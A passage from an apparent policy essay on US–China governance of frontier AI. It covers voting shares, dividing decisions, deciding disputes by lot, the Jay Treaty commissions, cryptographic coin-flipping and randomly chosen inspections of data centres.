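Decisions such as releasing a model's weights would need two-thirds of the votes. The main proposal also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree, but the draft treaty in its appendix leaves this out. If every share carried a vote, the United States and all the other founders together would have 67 percent, just over the two-thirds needed. The United States could block any major decision by itself.

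China would be welcome to join, but not as a founder, because MacAskill presumes Washington wouldn't accept it as one. Even if China bought every share on sale, it would have well under the third of the votes needed to block a major decision. The project could therefore act when the two powers disagreed, but only because China would have agreed in advance to be outvoted. Beijing might accept this if it would otherwise have no influence over a project that was about to succeed, but it seems unlikely to do so while it can build its own frontier models.

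### Divided decisions in the three disputes

In the dispute over the American training run, giving one government the final say only decides whose figure is official. Under a territorial split it would be the American figure of 0.8 units, and under a subject split it might be the Chinese figure of 1.4. The founders can instead divide the right to investigate. Each side could have a few decisive votes a year for sending a panel or an umpire to examine a run. It would then save those votes for the runs that worried it most.

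Next year's limit is better suited to a division, because the governments want different things. Under a territorial split, the United States would allow its companies 4 units and China would limit its own to 1, though probably not for long. Under the subject split, the United States would set the limit for both. China would therefore have a strong reason to insist that the limit fall within a range, perhaps 1 to 2 units, and to use its control over the release of weights to keep the larger models from spreading.

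Dividing decisions in advance is the fastest design so far for the emergency. Officials need only look up who decides or count the votes, which they could do within minutes. But if China decides about Chinese models, the model keeps running. If the United States has the final say or uses enough votes, it can order a halt, and China must then obey its rival's order about a computer on Chinese territory.

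If each government has the final say on certain subjects, its decisions on them bind the other without fresh consent each time. No outsider judges either government, and most subjects require no exchange of secrets. This arrangement matches much of what Washington and Beijing have asked for. But both have objected to outside control in general, and they may find a rival's final say over their own laboratories harder to accept than a neutral engineer's opinion. A subject split would therefore probably have to exclude powers to enter a data centre or shut down a model, at least at first.

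A security exception would be particularly damaging to a vote budget. Jackson and Sonnenschein found that their method can satisfy voters who are free to refuse the whole package, but can break down if voters may opt out of single decisions, because they can then misstate their preferences and withdraw from any decision where that goes badly. A government that could declare any lost vote a security matter could do the same. The founders could discourage withdrawal by making a government that takes a decision out of the budget forfeit the votes it spent on that decision, and by returning the other side's votes.

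## Deciding by lot

A government that would never let its rival or a foreign judge overrule it might still accept a coin toss. A toss takes minutes and gives both sides the same chance.

An equal-seat body could draw lots to choose between the two governments' proposals, such as training limits of 1 unit and 4 units. It could also use lots to choose who decides, such as an umpire or the last member of an odd-numbered panel, or to choose which data centres and records inspectors examine. Washington and Beijing already accept random selection of some inspection sites, but choosing between their policies at random would be a much bigger step.

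### Reasons to leave a decision to chance

In *Taming Chance*, the political theorist Elster (1987) argues that lotteries make sense when the options are equally good, when they can't be compared, or when the burden of comparing them would outweigh the benefit of choosing the better one. One of his examples is child custody. He thinks courts usually can't tell which of two fit parents would be better for the child, and that the long fight over the question is itself harmful.

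Drawing lots between two options picks the better one 50 percent of the time. Suppose an inquiry would raise that to 90 percent. On average, it would prevent 40 percent of the harm the wrong choice would do. If the time and quarrelling it takes count as 1 unit of harm, the inquiry is worth holding only when the wrong choice would do more than 2.5 units. A dispute about the format of incident reports probably falls below that threshold, while a dispute about a dangerous model is far above it.

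Lots also remove some bad incentives, because bribes can't influence a random draw. Peter Stone, another political theorist, thinks this is the main point of using them. In *Three Arguments for Lotteries*, he reduces the usual arguments from indeterminacy, fairness and incentives to one "sanitizing effect". A lottery decides without using any reasons, so it excludes good reasons along with bad ones. According to a review of his book *The Luck of the Draw* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Stone would use a lottery when the bad reasons it excludes outweigh the good ones it excludes.

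By that test, frontier AI is a mixed case. In a dispute over next year's training limit, a toss would exclude each government's wish to help its own companies, but also any evidence that larger models are dangerous. If a limit of 4 units carried a real risk of catastrophe, deciding by toss would only halve that risk. So the two sides should use their evidence first, and toss only between options that the evidence can't rank.

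A draw can also save face. Elster describes how English communities before the Civil War tried to choose members of Parliament without a contest, because rejection dishonoured the loser. When too many candidates came forward, local magistrates sometimes suggested drawing lots, so that the loser would be rejected by chance. Candidates didn't always agree. One refused because people might think rumours about him had put voters off.

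Most people dislike deciding serious matters by lot. An English ruling of 1665 let deadlocked juries cast lots to avoid a retrial, but the courts reversed it eleven years later, and the practice became a serious misdemeanour. Elster's explanation for the dislike is that people hate to admit that reason has limits, and "prefer the rituals of reason". In *Random Justice* (1999), Duxbury also considers the aversion understandable but not necessarily rational. A Times Higher Education review of the book, *Play the lottery, win a million pounds or a legal ruling* (1999), reports that Duxbury thinks people want answers they can attribute to somebody. The aversion has some basis, since an American president who lost a toss over AI policy could explain to Congress why they had agreed to it but could give no reason for the result.

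### Why a toss doesn't reward moderation

Final-offer arbitration rewards moderate proposals, but a coin gives a government a 50 percent chance whatever it proposes. Its expected loss is

½ × (loss under its own proposal) + ½ × (loss under the other side's proposal)

Each government controls only its own proposal, so it does best by proposing exactly what it wants. In the hypothetical dispute over next year's limit, China therefore proposes 1 unit and the United States proposes 4. Exaggerating wouldn't help the United States, because if it proposed 7 and won the toss, the limit would be higher than it wants. The toss leads both governments to make honest proposals, but it doesn't bring those proposals closer together.

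The same is true when the draw selects a person. A neutral nominee is no more likely to be drawn than a partisan one, so each side will probably nominate someone who favors it.

### How the prospect of a toss can produce a deal

Two governments that dread a coin toss may settle before it happens. How much they dread it depends on how fast their losses grow as the limit moves away from the one they want. Suppose each government's loss is the square of that distance, so that a miss of 3 units is nine times as bad as a miss of 1. If one government wants a limit of 1 and the other wants 4, a toss between the two gives each an even chance of losing 0 or 9, an average of 4.5.

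China will prefer an agreed limit of *x* to the toss if (x − 1)² is less than 4.5, or *x* is below about 3.1. The United States will prefer it if (4 − x)² is less than 4.5, or *x* is above about 1.9. Both therefore prefer any limit between about 1.9 and 3.1 to the toss. At 2.5, each loses 2.25, half its expected loss from the toss.

Duxbury suggests that some judges might work "in the shadow" of a lottery, which would decide the case if they missed a deadline. Similarly, an AI body could give ministers 60 days to agree on a limit and toss a coin on the 61st if they hadn't. Unlike most defaults, this toss would hurt both governments equally.

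The result depends heavily on the shape of the losses, and on whether both governments would obey a toss they lost.

| Assumption | China accepts | US accepts | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses grow with the square of distance | up to 3.1 | from 1.9 | 1.9 to 3.1 |
| Losses grow in proportion to distance | up to 2.5 | from 2.5 | only 2.5 |
| China's losses grow with the square root of distance, US losses with the square | up to 1.75 | from 1.9 | nothing |
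| Losses grow with the square, but China obeys a lost toss only half the time | up to 2.5 | from 1.4 | 1.4 to 2.5 |

If losses are proportional to distance, as in the earlier examples about defaults, a guaranteed 2.5 is no better than the toss, so the governments have no particular reason to settle. In the square-root case, China minds a small miss almost as much as a large one, so it is willing to gamble on getting its way completely. No limit then suits both sides, and they toss.

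The last row assumes that both governments see a 50% chance that China would ignore a loss, leaving the limit at 1. China then has less to fear from the toss and the United States has less to gain, so the range of possible deals moves towards China's position. If China were certain to ignore a loss, the only limit both would accept in place of a toss would be 1. A lottery therefore needs a penalty for ignoring the result, and without a court the winner would have to impose it.

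A government could also use the toss as a threat. During the talks, the United States might say it will enter 7 rather than 4. That would raise China's expected loss from the toss to 18 and the United States' to only 9, so China would accept any limit up to about 5.2. The founders can make this threat fairly empty by collecting sealed proposals only after the talks have failed. By then the threat can no longer affect the talks, so the United States does best to enter 4.

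### Tossing only between tolerable options

A coin toss between limits of 1 and 4 leaves one side with the result it likes least. The founders could instead list seven possible limits, from 1 to 4 in steps of half a unit, have each government mark the ones it could accept, and draw one at random from those both marked.

If each country may mark as few options as it likes, both will be tempted to mark only their favourites. If they mark no option in common, the default applies. When the default is this year's limit of 1, China has little reason to mark anything else.

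Requiring each government to mark a minimum number of options solves this. If each must mark at least four of the seven, they must share at least one. China would probably mark the four lowest and the United States the four highest, so 2.5 would be the only shared option and no draw would be needed. If each had to mark five, they would share 2, 2.5 and 3, and a draw among these would leave neither government more than 2 units from its ideal.

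But a government that has to mark five options may have to mark one it can't tolerate, and a government that objects strongly enough will ignore the draw. Whoever writes the list also decides which options fall in the middle. This method therefore suits disputes where the two sides already agree on the outer limits of what is safe. Experts from both countries could set those limits before the governments start marking.

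### The Jay Treaty commissions

The United States has drawn lots with a rival power before. In 1794, eleven years after the War of Independence formally ended, it was still quarrelling with Britain about debts, borders and captured ships. The Jay Treaty, formally the *Treaty of Amity, Commerce and Navigation*, sent these disputes to three commissions.

Two of the commissions heard money claims. One, in Philadelphia, heard claims from British merchants whom Americans had owed money since before the Revolutionary War. The other, in London, mainly heard claims from Americans whose ships Britain had seized during its war with France. Each government named two members to each commission, and those four had to choose a fifth unanimously. If they couldn't agree, each side proposed one name, and they chose between the two by lot with all four present. The five could then decide by majority, and both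 governments had to accept the awards as final.

The four original members failed to agree on a fifth in either city. Each side then put forward its own nationals for the draw, although the treaty didn't require it, according to Schwarzenberger (1978) in *Present-Day Relevance of the Jay Treaty Arbitrations*. One would expect this, because naming a moderate candidate doesn't improve a side's odds in a draw. The Philadelphia draw chose John Guillemard, who was British. The London draw chose John Trumbull, an American painter who had been Jay's secretary during the negotiations. Each group of claimants therefore had its claims heard by a commission with a majority from its own country.

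In Philadelphia the commissioners soon argued about which claims the treaty covered. The three British members wanted to settle this by majority vote, which they would always win. The two Americans replied that they could withdraw from any case they thought was outside the commission's powers, and they did. The treaty required at least one member from each side to be present, so the commission stopped work. The US Secretary of State had also complained that Guillemard joined his British colleagues' private deliberations and came to meetings with his mind made up.

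The London commission had the same argument with the roles reversed. The American majority said the commission could rule on its own powers, and the two British members disagreed. The British foreign secretary told the British members to decide every question according to their consciences, and the dispute faded. But Britain later withdrew its members in retaliation for the American walkout in Philadelphia, leaving more than 400 claims pending.

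The governments resolved this themselves in a convention of January 1802, under which the United States paid $2,664,000 for the British debts and the Philadelphia commission closed. The London commission resumed work after a gap of two and a half years and finished in 1804. Payments on the American claims it settled came to $11,650,000.

The draws filled both seats, which negotiation had failed to do, but they couldn't make anyone trust the people chosen. The two governments were also lucky that each won once. Two fair draws give both seats to the same side half the time, and a government facing two hostile majorities might have abandoned the treaty. Drawing only for the first seat and giving the second to the side that lost would be safer. An AI agreement could also bar American and Chinese nationals from the draw, so that a partisan nominee would at least come from a third country.

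The remaining commission had just three members and had to decide which river the 1783 peace treaty meant by the St Croix. It needed no draw because its British and American members agreed on the third, Egbert Benson, an American who was related to the British member and had grown up with his family. The three reached a unanimous decision. The prospect of a draw may have encouraged the first two to agree on Benson, but it probably mattered more that they both knew and trusted him.

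### Tossing a coin with a rival

In the eighteenth century the commissioners could watch a hand go into a hat. Two governments that want to toss a coin over a secure line have a harder problem, since whoever does the tossing can lie about the result. They can solve it in four steps:

1. Each government picks a long secret number at random.
2. Each sends the other a digital fingerprint of its number, which commits it to the number without revealing it.
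3. Once both fingerprints have arrived, each reveals its number, and the other checks it against the fingerprint.
4. They add the numbers. If the sum is odd, the United States wins, and if it is even, China wins.

If either number is truly random, the sum is equally likely to be odd or even, whatever the other government picked. The numbers must be long, or a government could compute the fingerprint of every possible number until it found a match.

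*Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981) describes an early version of this idea. In its example, a divorced couple, Alice and Bob, live in different cities and want to decide who gets the car. In the simplest form, Alice picks a secret number and sends Bob a scrambled version that he can't reverse. Bob guesses whether the number is odd or even, and Alice then reveals it. She can't change the number after hearing his guess because Bob already has the scrambled version.

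The weakness is that Alice learns the result first, so if Bob has guessed correctly, she can hang up before revealing her number. Blum relied on a court to make her finish, but Washington and Beijing have no such court. If Bob responds to a hang-up by tossing his own coin, Alice wins half the time on the first toss and half of the remaining cases on the second, so her chance rises from 50 percent to 75.

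Longer exchanges can shrink this advantage but never remove it. The computer scientist Cleve showed this in the 1980s, in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, for cases where half the participants may cheat, which with two parties means one. Roughly, each party needs an answer ready at every step in case the other quits. Before the first message these answers are unrelated, so they match half the time, and by the end they must always match. At some point in between they must become more likely to match, and a party that quits around then can tilt the result.

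*From Fairness to Full Security in Multiparty Computation* (2021) states that if honest parties always end with the same answer, a quitter can shift the odds by at least ½ ÷ (4r + 1), where *r* is the number of rounds. For 100 rounds, that is about an eighth of a percentage point. Moran, Naor and Segev found a protocol whose bias shrinks at the same rate as Cleve's limit, according to *Tighter Bounds on Multi-Party Coin Flipping via Augmented Weak Martingales* (2021).

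If whoever quits the toss loses it, Cleve's result is nearly harmless for a tie-breaker. The result still holds, but a party that quits can then tilt the odds only towards its own defeat. The founders should avoid the more natural rule that quitting cancels the toss. *An Almost-Optimally Fair Three-Party Coin-Flipping Protocol* (2021) notes that protocols with negligible bias exist under that rule, but they protect only tosses that the parties finish, so a government that liked the default outcome could cancel every toss it was about to lose.

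The two sides could also use a public randomness service. America's NIST publishes a new random number every minute, though Beijing might suspect that American officials knew the numbers in advance. The League of Entropy, which American, Swiss and Chilean organisations founded in 2019, generates its numbers jointly so that no single member can predict or control them. The governments would agree in advance to use the number that appears at noon on a certain date. They could also each reveal a secret number at 11am and add both to the noon number. As long as neither government could predict or alter the noon number, neither would know the result when it revealed its own, so neither would gain by quitting.

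The two delegations could also meet and draw a ball from an urn, but they would have to mix the balls well. Elster reports that in the American military draft lottery of 1940, none of the numbers between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400 of 9,000 draws. Poor mixing can produce such a result without any cheating, but a government that had just lost the draw would be unlikely to believe that.

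### Drawing what to inspect

Random choice is much easier to accept for inspections than for policies. Both governments have accepted it since 1997 under the Chemical Weapons Convention. For many ordinary chemical plants, the treaty has the OPCW choose at random which to visit, for example with special software. The draw takes account of geographical balance and what the inspectors know about each plant. The treaty caps these visits at 20 a year for any one country, or fewer if the country has few plants. Both governments also admit the IAEA to some of their civilian nuclear sites, where its inspectors can check a random sample of items rather than all of them.

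An inspection of a site drawn by lot accuses nobody, just like a routine visit, and neither government can use the choice of sites to harass a particular company. Companies can't prepare one site and neglect the rest, because they don't know which one the inspectors will visit. Under New START, the visiting inspectors chose the site, which also kept the host from knowing it in advance but let the inspectors follow up their suspicions. An AI agreement could combine the two methods, drawing most sites by lot and letting inspectors choose a few.

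Deterrence depends heavily on the number of visits. Suppose each country declares 50 data centres and inspectors visit 5 of the other side's every three months, so that each site has a 10 percent chance of a visit in any quarter. If a site breaks the rules for two years, and a visit always uncovers this, its chance of being caught is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57 percent. But a company that needs only three months for a secret run has a 90 percent chance of going undetected. A penalty would deter it only if it were more than nine times the gain. If the company or its government believed that the run would give it a decisive lead, no penalty might be large enough.

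A weighted draw helps somewhat. Elster notes that Georgia's 1832 land lottery gave orphans and veterans two chances and most citizens one. Inspectors could similarly enter each of the ten largest data centres five times and each of the others once. Each of the ten largest would then have about a 27 percent chance of a visit each quarter, and each of the others about 6 percent.

A fair draw also requires an accurate list. Elster describes a court case in Atlantic City, where officials chose jurors from a list of about 180,000 names although only 130,000 people were of the right age, so many people had two chances of selection. With data centres, omissions are the greater danger, because an undeclared site cannot be drawn. Random inspections would therefore have to be combined with intelligence and challenge inspections.

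Inspectors could choose by lot which records to read as well as which sites to visit. A company would keep all its scheduling logs, and inspectors would ask for the logs from a few randomly chosen days. The draw should come after the company has committed to the logs, for example with digital fingerprints, so that it can't rewrite the logs for the chosen days.

### Where a draw would help

A coin toss would be a poor way to choose between 0.8 and 1.4 units in the dispute over an American training run, since the company's records could probably show which figure is right. A toss would also encourage false accusations, because China could challenge every American run and win half of the disputes. A company that had broken the limit would be cleared half the time.

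If the evidence stays uncertain, the governments could divide the consequences instead of drawing lots. Elster describes a Swedish rule under which two men who are equally likely to be a child's father share the cost of supporting the child. In the earlier example of pooled estimates, the chance that the American company had exceeded the limit was 46 percent. The company could lose 46 percent of the training allowance it would have forfeited for a proven violation. A lottery could still choose which days' logs the experts read or which of several acceptable umpires takes the case.

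A coin toss is much better suited to setting next year's limit, because the prospect of a toss may push the governments towards a limit near 2.5. But they should agree beforehand on a range that both consider safe, because a toss that could result in a catastrophic limit is a bad tie-breaker, even if the threat of it usually produces a deal.

In the emergency, a coin toss would easily meet the 72-hour deadline, but it would make halting and not halting equally likely, even though the two possible mistakes are very different. Halting a harmless Chinese model for a few days would cost its owner some money, whereas leaving a dangerous one running could do far more harm. The reciprocal halt, which would require the United States to stop a comparable model of its own, accounts for this difference better. With a toss, Washington could also keep requesting halts and expect to win half of them.

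A toss between proposals requires no outside judge and reveals no secrets, so it avoids two of the main objections both governments have raised against adjudication. Random inspections do reveal secrets, though the governments can limit how many. Either draw can take place on a fixed date without fresh consent, but the loser still has to raise the limit or open the data centre. As with a vote budget, the loser could then claim a security exception. A government should therefore have to invoke the exception before the draw, when it doesn't know whether it will win.
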